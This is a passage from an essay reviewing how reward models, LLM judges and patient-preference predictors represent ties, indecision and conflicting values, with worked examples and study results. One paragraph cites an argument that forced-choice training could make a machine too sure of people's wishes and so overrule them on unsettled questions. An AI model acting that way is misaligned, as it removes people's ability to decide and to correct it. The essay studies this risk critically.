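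The paper's middle grade combines two states, "approximately equal" and unsure which is better. But the labels come from the HelpSteer datasets, whose annotators couldn't choose a middle grade. A model trained to predict that grade from these labels mostly learns when two out of three annotators will slightly prefer one reply and the third will slightly prefer the other.

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared their model's mistakes on RewardBench with those of a plain Bradley–Terry model. Their model made 282 mistakes, compared with 433 for the Bradley–Terry model, and it favoured the wrong reply by an average of 0.5 points rather than 3.8. They conclude that the remaining mistakes are low-confidence ones on ambiguous pairs. That conclusion seems too strong, because their training method penalises large boundaries and so tends to compress the whole scale. A gap of half a point may therefore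 reflect more confidence in their model than in the Bradley–Terry model.

They also moved every training label by one grade, enough to turn "equal" into "slightly better", and RewardBench scores barely changed. This suggests that losing ties would hardly affect scores on benchmarks like RewardBench.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. They don't ask for a grade of each preference's strength, because two annotators can agree on the better reply and still use the scale differently. If an annotator prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, training pushes the reward gap between A and B above the gap between C and D. In tests that used language-model judges' scores in place of human answers, one version of the method predicted the preferred reply about 8 percentage points more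 often than the best alternative.

That version represented weak and strong preferences equally in the training data. It got more of the weak preferences right but more of the strong ones wrong, and Chittepu and colleagues found that this trade-off can make the trained model's own replies worse. A developer who mainly wants good replies therefore has a reason to neglect weak preferences. The method also requires a winner in every pair, so it can represent a very weak preference but not a lack of preference.

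### Why annotators disagree

Once a developer has combined annotators' answers, disagreement between annotators can look the same as one annotator's uncertainty. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual answers in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the ratings. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

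The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
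| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Disputes about whether and how a chatbot should refuse a request were also common in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects what individuals want from a reply, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. The table supports this, though it classifies pairs by how the replies differ and does not include the annotators' explanations. The annotators also weren't asked to judge any pair twice, so some who disagreed may have been torn themselves.

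Prompts with several readings come closest to calling for a conditional answer from the annotator. One prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One reply described such a server, and the other began acting as one. An annotator might well think the better reply depends on what the user wanted, but she would have to guess or call a tie.

Zhang and colleagues checked how reward models score pairs of replies on which annotators' preferences diverge. A model that predicts ratings, trained on combined labels from HelpSteer2, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most of them saw a tie. The average gap for diverging pairs was 1.22, about halfway between, and it rose to 1.34 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides. The model had learned to score tied replies closer together, but it treated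 strongly disputed pairs more like clear wins than ties.

The researchers tested whether small gaps between the scores of two replies could help developers find disputed pairs. On a scale where 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means chance, every model that gives each reply a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on all the individual answers. Models that predict a spread of scores did better.

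Language models that judge replies have the same problem. On MultiPref, one such judge named a winner 73% of the time when people agreed on one, 43% of the time when most people saw a tie, and 74% of the time when people disagreed. For ambiguous prompts, judges gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.9 to replies that asked the user what she meant. Asking is often the right response to a conditional preference, so such scoring could make a chatbot less likely to ask about the missing condition.

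### Is a small score gap enough?

The standard method is defensible. A reward model is used to guide training, and Liu and colleagues argue that it only needs to capture the general direction of people's preferences. Predicting draws is useful in football, where a draw counts as a result, but a chatbot has to give some reply. If two replies are almost equally good, a calibrated model gives them almost the same score, and it hardly matters which one the chatbot learns to produce.

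Liu and colleagues' first experiment supports part of this. They trained one model only on winners, drawn at random according to the large reward model's probabilities, and another on the probabilities themselves. The first model's probabilities were nearly as accurate as the second's (an error of 0.574 against 0.571). Forced choices can therefore teach a model which comparisons are close, as long as undecided people choose at random and the developer keeps the pairs they were undecided about.

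Neither condition is safe to assume. Without the filter, most of the people it drew into "don't know" on the courts question would have chosen the same side as one another. Developers also often remove close pairs. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on clear pairs, its gaps between tied translations averaged just 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13. The model predicted a near-certain winner for most ties, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. Including the ties, even with arbitrary winners, cut the standard deviation to about 5, and the Rao–Kupper version cut it to 1.3.

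The other part of the defence is that some ties are careless. An annotator paid to read two long replies can save time by calling them equal, and the difference between the HelpSteer3 vendors suggests that working habits may affect how often people hedge. Developers could measure this by showing annotators some of their tied pairs again without the tie option. The second answers should mostly favour the reply that other annotators prefer if the ties were careless, and should be close to random if the annotators really found the replies equal.

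One problem would remain even with perfect calibration and careful annotators. If 100 people judged two pairs of replies, all of them might find the two replies in the first pair equally good. In the second pair, everyone might have a firm preference, with 50 preferring the short reply and 50 the long one.

- If the developer splits ties, both pairs get a gap of zero.
- If the developer drops ties, the first pair disappears from the data and the second gets a gap of zero.
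- If the developer fits Davidson's model to both pairs, each gets a gap of zero and the shared tie parameter is 2. The model then predicts 50% ties for each pair, when the true figures are 100% and 0%.

A chatbot can give either reply in the first case and satisfy everyone. In the second, either reply will disappoint half of its users, so it would do better to ask each user which they want or learn it from earlier conversations. The two cases can be told apart from the annotators' answers, but not from the trained reward model's score gap.

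## Reward models that output more than one score

A man with dementia keeps asking where his wife is, though she died last year. His daughter asks a chatbot what to tell him. One reply advises her to tell him the truth gently each time. Another advises her to say that her mother isn't here right now, and to ask him about her. Many people would be torn, because the truth respects him but makes him grieve again. An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, so it can only score the two about equally, as it would two replies that differ only by a comma.

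A reward model could output more than that. The figures below are invented, and each set averages 1.

| Output | Truthful reply | Comforting reply |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 1 | 1 |
| A distribution over scores | mean 1, standard deviation 2 | mean 1, standard deviation 2 |
| An interval | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Several scores, with no overall ranking | honesty 2.5, comfort −0.5 | honesty −0.5, comfort 2.5 |
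| A score that depends on context | 2 if he will remember the answer, 0 if he will forget it | 0 if he will remember the answer, 2 if he will forget it |

### A distribution over scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be who the annotator is, which instructions she followed or what mood she was in. Their model gives each reply a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

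P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Alvarez and Brehm's model of survey answers. Training works as it does for the Bradley–Terry model, except that it adjusts a standard deviation for each reply as well as a score. A second version of the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores instead.

If the truthful and comforting replies have equal means, each wins 50% of the time whatever their standard deviations are, so the model has to learn the spread from comparisons with other replies. For example, against a worse reply with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the truthful reply wins 83% of the time if its own standard deviation is 2, but 99.8% of the time if it is 0.5. The model therefore gives a wide distribution to a reply that keeps losing to much worse ones.

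Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried this on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number. The rest were equally likely to be worth twice their number or nothing, so they were also worth their own number on average. Ordinary preference learning ranks options by how often they win, so it ranks an option worth 0.9 on average level with one worth 0.4. The distributional model correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

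The researchers then used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They didn't tell the model which was which. They measured the share of the variation in scores that the replies account for, with the rest due to hidden context. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the measure detected the conflict. The version with a fixed list of scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The order is the same but the values are much lower, so the measure seems useful for comparing datasets but not for estimating how much hidden context matters in any one of them.

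The spread doesn't have to shrink with more data, so it is a better candidate than most for representing ambivalence. But it also reflects carelessness and disagreement between annotators, and the standard deviation alone doesn't distinguish these from ambivalence.

### An interval

Intervals look similar but measure the model's uncertainty about its score. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that output a score r and an uncertainty u, which give an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width. Comparing the top of one reply's interval with the bottom of the other's gives an upper bound on the probability that people prefer the first reply, and comparing its bottom with the other's top gives a lower bound. For the two replies to the daughter, the bounds are 17% and 83%.

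The comparison covers four ways of obtaining u:

- Several small networks score the reply using the same frozen language model, and u is the standard deviation of their scores.
- Several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, each adjust the whole language model, and u is again the standard deviation.
- One model scores the reply several times with different parts randomly switched off.
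- A Bayesian linear layer on top of a frozen language model calculates u from how well the training data cover replies of that kind.

The researchers trained these models on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. They count a prediction as confident if the two replies' intervals don't overlap, and their ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and 20 wrong, and is confident about 50 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Its score is 50/(80 + 0.2 × 20) − 4/(20 + 0.2 × 80), or 0.48. They also checked the calibration of the predicted probabilities and the bounds.

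The Bayesian layer had the best ranking score in most settings but did worse than the small networks on one of the three datasets. Both methods did much better when the frozen language model had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods in the two model sizes they examined closely, with errors below 0.1 for the probabilities and below 0.01 for the bounds. They didn't train a chatbot with any of the reward models. RewardBench has a correct answer for every pair, so the ranking score gives no credit for uncertainty on pairs where people are unsure.

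These intervals express estimation uncertainty only. *RewardUQ* assumes that each reply has a fixed true score and that all the randomness lies in how annotators choose. In the simplified Bayesian layer it uses, u depends on which pairs the annotators compared, not on which reply won. If 100 annotators compare the truthful reply with the comforting one, the intervals have the same width whether all 100 choose the truthful reply or they split 50 to 50. Four times as much data of the same kind roughly halves the width. With enough data, the model would estimate an even split on the daughter's question with almost no uncertainty, even though people were still just as torn.

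### Rankings with gaps

Another approach is to let annotators say that two options are incomparable and to keep the answer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four answers: A is better, B is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Their model gives every option a score on each of several objectives, and the developer has to fix the number of objectives in advance. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be A's leads over B. The four answers then get these scores:

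- A is better: (d₁ + d₂)/2
- B is better: −(d₁ + d₂)/2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ × |d₁ − d₂|/√2 + β

The model turns these into probabilities with the formula that McElfresh and colleagues used for coin flips. Here α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive she is to conflict. The truthful reply leads the comforting one by 3 points on honesty and trails it by 3 on comfort. Suppose somebody also rewrites the truthful reply so that it gains 2 points on both. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model predicts:

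| A compared with B | A better | B better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and comforting | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| Improved truthful and truthful | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| Improved truthful and comforting | 9% | 0% | 3% | 87% |

The small-improvement test checks for this pattern, which the models of ties can't sustain through repeated improvements. However, the formula measures how unequal the two leads are, which isn't quite the same as conflict. With the same settings, a reply that is 5 points more honest and exactly as comforting comes out as incomparable 70% of the time, even though it is no worse on either score. A smaller γ avoids this but also makes the model less sensitive to real conflicts.

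Training is also harder, because Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a convex loss. Training can therefore settle on a solution that isn't the best. Their bound on the resulting error grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. Comparisons also don't fully determine the objectives. With two objectives, it's impossible to tell from comparisons which score is honesty and which is comfort, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well. The work is theoretical, with a small grid-world illustration and no human data, and it doesn't cover cases where people can't compare two options because the request is unclear.

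The result is a set of policies in which no policy beats another on every objective. Someone then has to pick one, usually by choosing weights. With equal weights, the truthful and comforting replies tie at 1 again, so they are incomparable only until that choice is made.

Having several objectives also doesn't show that anyone is undecided. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that pooling the judgments of different annotators can produce a cycle that no single score fits. This can happen even if every annotator has a complete ranking. The "incomparable" label is better evidence of indecision because one person applies it to one pair.

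### A score that depends on context

The daughter's answer may depend on whether her father will remember what she tells him. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of a reply as u(a, z), where a is the reply and z is the hidden context. If annotators know z and the developer records it, the reward model can take z as an input, which is the nearest formal equivalent of "it depends".

The developer would train such a model by having annotators compare the same two replies under each condition. With the scores in the first table, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the truthful reply an 88% chance of winning if the father will remember and 12% if he will forget. If both conditions are equally common and nobody records which one applied, these average to 50%, which looks like indifference.

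Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons depend on hidden context, no method can always recover even the order of the options' average values, however many comparisons it has. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. A model that took income as an input could keep the grant in answers to the students who need it.

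They tried a crude version of such conditioning by training separate models on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tested these models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |

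Each separate model does better than the mixed one on its own question, but something still has to determine which question applies to each prompt. Drago and colleagues mention a more flexible method, by Mu and colleagues, that collects comparisons made under a stated weighting of the objectives.

A conditional score only helps if someone thought to include the right condition. If the daughter doesn't mention her father's memory, the chatbot has to ask her or average over the possibilities, and averaging brings back the tie. Some people would also remain torn after learning every relevant fact. A conditional model would still need a way to represent their indecision, because "it depends" would be the wrong description of it.

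### What happens when a chatbot trains on these outputs

A developer can collect any of this information and then not use it. Chatbot training usually discards the spread of scores and maximises their average, minus a penalty for departing from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. The best solution multiplies each reply's earlier probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the two replies were equally likely before training. If the truthful reply scores 0.1 higher, which corresponds to 52.5% of annotators choosing it, the trained chatbot will give it about 88% of the time.

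Pessimistic training does use the spread, by assuming the worst about uncertain replies, to stop the chatbot from exploiting replies that the reward model overrates. A third reply, which tells the daughter to ask her father's doctor, might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its mean is lower than those of the other two replies. But at the 1st percentile it scores about −0.7, while they score about −3.7, so a chatbot that maximises this percentile tells her to ask the doctor.

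Siththaranjan and colleagues tested scoring replies by the 1st percentile on jailbreaks. With the fixed list of scores, the share of harmful replies preferred fell from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. With the mean-and-variance version, it fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy dropped by two points. This is a good result because a reply that is both helpful and harmful should be avoided. But the daughter's question produces the same kind of spread without being dangerous, and avoiding that spread leaves her without an answer. The accuracy figures pool all the ordinary prompts, so detecting this problem would require separate figures for prompts with a wide spread.

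Penalising estimation uncertainty should be less of a problem in principle. If annotators have compared many replies to questions like the daughter's, the intervals are narrow even if the annotators split evenly. But developers often delete ties and close calls before training, so the questions people are torn about can end up with the least data and the widest intervals. Pessimism would then steer the chatbot away from those questions because of how developers cleaned the data.

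In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sample several replies, take the one the reward model scores highest, and lower its score relative to typical replies, as long as the model still predicts the annotators' choices well. This method needs no separate penalty for each uncertain reply. Summaries picked with the resulting model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. The researchers warn that too much pessimism makes training reject good replies. Whether this would affect the daughter's question probably depends on the data again, because only recorded comparisons keep a reply's score from falling.

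### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

When a reward model is uncertain about a pair of replies, a developer can have a stronger model judge the pair. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a model that compares two replies and also measures how far the pair is from its training data. Pairs whose distance exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, which can choose either reply or call a tie.

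On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, while sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 89.1%. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, sending 44.1% of the pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random pairs. A chatbot trained this way won 29.8% of comparisons on one test, instead of 28.1%.

The researchers deliberately don't send a pair to the judge just because preferences are evenly divided, since they regard that uncertainty as inherent in human preference and don't expect a judge to reduce it much. They are right to distinguish divided preferences from unfamiliar questions, but the routing can't fully separate the two. If the daughter's question is unlike anything in the training data, it goes to the judge whether or not people are torn about it. The judge may call a tie, which counts as 50%.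 If it picks a side, the method treats the verdict as nearly certain. A certainty of 99%, for example, means a score gap of 4.6 points for a preference that no person has expressed. This could happen often, since Zhang and colleagues' judge named a winner in 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed. Xu, Lu and colleagues mention that the most uncertain pairs could go to human annotators instead.

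Uncertainty estimates can also determine which pairs get labeled. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence bounds to choose pairs that probably differ greatly in quality, and a language model then labels them. This matched or beat older methods with as little as a sixth of the data, but it would tend to pair the truthful reply with an obviously bad one and skip the comparison that people find hard.

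Forced choices cause a further problem if the system also has to decide whether to leave a choice to the person. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare may reverse her choices, and so will look partly irrational to a machine that learns from them. They cite an earlier result that a machine has less reason to defer to a person if it considers her irrational and is too sure of what she wants. Forced choices could therefore make a machine overrule people on questions they haven't settled. They propose dropping the completeness assumption, which holds that a person can compare any two options.

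### Training annotators to fit the model

All these methods change the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. They all learned the same scoring rule, in which each move subtracted a point, a coin added one and reaching the destination added 50.

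Someone who knows the rule can still compare two paths in different ways. She can add up the points each path collected, or she can ask how far each departed from the best possible driving. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the destination may win by the first standard and lose by the second. A reward model has to assume one standard, and it learns the wrong rewards if people use the other. The researchers tried to move people towards each standard in three ways:

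- They displayed the relevant number beside each path. This worked for both standards (p < 0.01, with about 40 people per group).
- They taught people to calculate the number. This also worked for both (p < 0.01, with 10 people per group). When people learned the method on one task and used it on another, only the points standard carried over. The researchers suspect that the other calculation wore people out.
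- They changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The effects were small, and only the first wording had a significant one (p < 0.05, with 9 people per group).

In a version of the task with random events, a question meant to encourage a third standard significantly moved people towards the decision-making standard instead. The learned rewards usually improved after these interventions, but teaching people to add up points made the rewards worse in one experiment.

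There is a reasonable case for doing this. The interventions are meant to change how people report their values, not the values themselves. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, so inconsistent answers to it aren't evidence of ambivalence. Every interface influences its users, so a developer may as well choose the influence deliberately.

But the case depends on a known scoring rule, which the daughter's question lacks. Annotators trained to judge replies by honesty would all choose the truthful one. Their answers would fit the model, and nobody looking at the data could tell that they had been torn. The study can't show how often training hides indecision, because the researchers excluded every pair that a participant marked "can't tell". A future study could easily compare how often participants give that answer before and after training. If the rate fell, asking them again later without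 the training could show whether they had made up their minds or just learned what to say.

The same technique could preserve ambivalence if developers asked more than one question and kept the answers separate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets for different standards, because each contains information the other lacks. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. Annotators could say which reply to the daughter is more honest, which is more comforting and which they would send, with "I can't choose" as a possible answer to the last question. Much like Kaplan's two ratings, the separate answers would show an annotator's reasons for favoring each reply. They would also identify which objective each score represents in a model that outputs several.

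## Software that answers for an undecided person

Suppose the father with dementia gets pneumonia and can't say whether he wants antibiotics. Most US states let a relative decide and expect the relative to choose what he would have chosen, a rule known as substituted judgment. His daughter may not know what that is, and he may never have made up his mind. Several research groups want software to help her answer, or even to answer instead of her. Such software would be a preference proxy, a system that states or acts on a person's preferences in that person's place.

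### From population surveys to a personal model

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, proposed predicting a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. A doctor would enter details such as the patient's illness, age, education and ancestry, and a program would estimate how likely such a person is to want the treatment. Later papers call such a program a patient preference predictor.

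The proposal responds to how often relatives are wrong. In 16 studies, researchers asked patients what they would want in hypothetical situations, mostly life-threatening ones, and asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answer. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked themselves did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't help. (That last finding may not hold everywhere. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion went with much better predictions.)

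Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with a simple rule that treats all patients alike. It assumes that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage. These cases were probably easier than average.

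Accuracy here means agreement with the patient's answer to a questionnaire. An answer from a patient who had thought about comas for years counts the same as one from a patient who had never thought about them before ticking a box. If the second patient would have ticked a different box a month later, nobody could have predicted the answer reliably.

Critics objected that the program would treat a patient as an average member of his demographic groups. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records, social media posts and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment he would want, how he would want the decision made (including how far to involve his family), and how certain he is about both.

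The last of these would allow for indecision, but the proposal doesn't explain how to measure it. Earp and colleagues suggest that the model state its degree of confidence, which would discourage over-reliance and more realistically represent patients who are themselves uncertain. But stated confidence covers only estimation uncertainty, so a model trained on a patient's diaries might be very confident that he never made up his mind.

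*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had completed and formally tested the full system by April 2026. According to the paper, Starke and colleagues used other machine-learning methods in 2025 to build a related prototype, which reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. Surrogates are usually about as accurate. Two of the prototype's developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised proposal as too optimistic.

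### Patients without a settled preference

The share of patients who are undecided depends on the question. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six goals, and 3% of the answers were "don't know". 8% of people gave that answer about extending life, the goal most directly relevant to life support. In *Patient and doctor attitudes and beliefs concerning perioperative do not resuscitate orders* (2013), 77% of patients said they had decided about resuscitation in case they became seriously ill, so up to 23% had not.

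A patient can also have general views about treatment but no preference about a particular situation. *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease* describes patients who could say that they wanted to continue dialysis, or that they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state. But many of them couldn't state a preference for specific hypothetical circumstances, which is the kind of preference a predictor has to provide.

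Changes of mind are more common than "don't know" answers. Only 33 of 54 frail patients rated the importance of extending life consistently over 24 weeks. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (2025), a systematic review, reports that more than half of patients had unstable goals or preferences in 10 of 25 studies. Among the better studies, instability was more common when researchers had asked more often, but it was not clearly related to the time between questions.

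That pattern fits wavering better than gradual conversion. Someone who gives her favoured answer 85% of the time has a 26% chance of changing her answer between two interviews, and a 48% chance of changing it at least once over four, however close together the interviews are. The regression covered only 15 studies, though, so it could easily have missed an effect of time.

The people who most need a predictor are those without a clear advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes in case she loses the ability to decide. They may also be the hardest to predict. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites research in which people changed their minds more often about treatment decisions that they had not put in a directive.

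Other patients have a preference but don't want it to decide their treatment. In *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000) analysed two groups of US hospital patients. If they could no longer decide for themselves, 70.8% of the older patients and 78.0% of the seriously ill ones would want their family and doctor to decide about resuscitation rather than follow the patient's stated preference.

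Some of these patients may have assumed that their families knew what they wanted. Earp and colleagues cite a later finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. But an 81-year-old man interviewed for *Experiences of Older Adults with Frailty Not Completing an Advance Directive* wanted his son to decide because watching the treatment would break his children's hearts. That reason doesn't depend on how well the son can guess. A program could correctly predict which treatment this man would pick for himself and still go against his wish to let his son decide.

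### Can a prediction invent a preference?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor of a patient's preferences is redundant when she has left clear evidence of them and misleading when she hasn't. Suppose that Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. If she recently messaged a friend that she could imagine nothing worse than paralysis, her family can read the message. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, such as that Alice wants to stay on life support. Nobody will be able to tell that it based this answer on patterns in its general training data.

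In a third version of the case, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin. Recently she told a friend she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to give the view that appears most often in her messages. This guess is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, add that even an accurate prediction is not a decision by the patient. A patient who writes an advance directive exercises her right to decide, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what she might have decided. Under the widely accepted order they describe, surrogates should follow the patient's expressed wishes if there are any, and otherwise infer her likely wishes from her values and past choices. If they know nothing about her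 preferences or values, they should act in her best interests.

An invented preference could do harm. If nobody knows anything about Alice's values, her doctors and family should be asking what would be best for her. A program that always produces an answer could keep them from asking that question.

In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues reply to the published critics of their proposal. They argue mainly that the alternative is no better, since surrogates also guess and some patients have no surrogate. They would use the program alongside relatives and doctors, who would still make the final decision. They regard the risk that a model falls back on its general training as a technical problem to be settled by building and testing the system.

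This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't fully answer the charge that the software invents preferences. A daughter can say that her father never talked about it, but a program will do the equivalent only if its developers make "no settled preference" a possible output and check that it appears for the right people.

Earp and colleagues also say that they aren't trying to predict every choice a patient would make. If a man would refuse an injection only because he is terrified of needles, they would rather follow his deeper values. This approach helps with patients who have never considered a treatment, because their values may still favour one answer, but it doesn't help with Alice, whose values support conflicting answers.

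*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. Proponents could also use this split to defend the software, because the factual question can have an answer even if the patient never formed a preference. People with no opinion about the courts would mostly have picked the same side if pressed, and Alice might predictably say yes to life support if a doctor asked her. The prediction would then be accurate, but it's doubtful that an answer she would have given only under pressure should decide whether she lives.

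Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool that quotes the patient's own statements for and against a treatment, with their dates and sources. For Alice it would show both the church's view and her doubts, and if she had written nothing relevant it might return nothing. A drawback is that relatives may read private messages and still have to make the decision. The tool also seems less useful when the evidence consists of hundreds of remarks that each reveal a little about her values. A list of quotations doesn't combine them into an overall judgment, and surrogates aren't very good at doing so, even though they already know a good deal about the patient.

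These tools are difficult to test because nobody can check the answer once the patient can no longer give it, so researchers have to test on people who can still speak. They could at least let those people answer "I don't know" or "let my daughter decide", and score the software on those answers too.

### Simulated citizens who discuss a question

Undecided citizens can still make up their minds during a public debate. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Its members answered a survey at the start, studied material from both sides, and then met for three days.

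Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce this with six language models. For each model, they created 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case, then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The researchers asked them to choose a side and, in a separate version of the question, also let them reserve judgment.

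| | Undecided at the start | Undecided at the end | "Resume" at the start | "Resume" at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 35.8% | 3.3% | 57.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 11% | 0% | 47.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 67% | 0% | 69.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37% | 9% | 43.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 20% | 2% | 28.7% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46% | 27% | 51.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 31% | 7% | 89.0% | 43.0% |

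About a third of the real panel's members went from undecided to decided. The "resume" columns make the panel look as though it hardly moved because they count only those who took a side. If nobody else switched, about 63% of the newly decided chose to resume construction. A proxy that had assigned each undecided member a side on the first day would have missed the main change in the panel, which was undecided members making up their minds.

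GPT-4.1-mini started with almost the right share of undecided agents, but the match may be a coincidence, since the other models ranged from 11% to 67%. The paper doesn't report whether the undecided agents were the ones built from undecided people. The first-wave records contain those people's answers, so the researchers could check this.

The starting positions were also wrong in a broader test, in which 640 simulated Koreans chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The models' results differed from the survey results by 23 to 31 points on average. For example, all of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of people. When the personas instead rated each position separately from 0 to 2, more than 99% gave at least 1 to both positions on seven of the eight questions. These ratings may show only that the personas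 approve of any reasonable policy, although separate ratings can reveal mixed feelings in people.

Many agents changed their answers during discussion, but mostly not because of what other agents said. In groups that began evenly divided on the policy questions, 41 to 50% of agents switched sides, depending on the model. When each agent saw only its own earlier remarks, 39 to 44% switched, and the groups ended with nearly the same split as they did after full discussion. Repeating the question without discussion changed 5 to 30% of answers. Reminding agents once of the side they had chosen cut switching during discussion to 15% or less in every model.

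Jang and colleagues also showed the reactor agents an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. Between 81 and 93% switched when the prompt presented the argument as their own previous remark, but only 10 to 57% did when it was attributed to another participant. The agents seem to follow their own earlier text more than what others say, although the researchers don't settle why. The real panel also had expert presentations, question sessions and moderators, and their absence from the simulation could explain some of the difference in outcomes.

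### What a proxy can do instead of guessing

A program that has to act for an undecided person has several options.

| Action | When it is available | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
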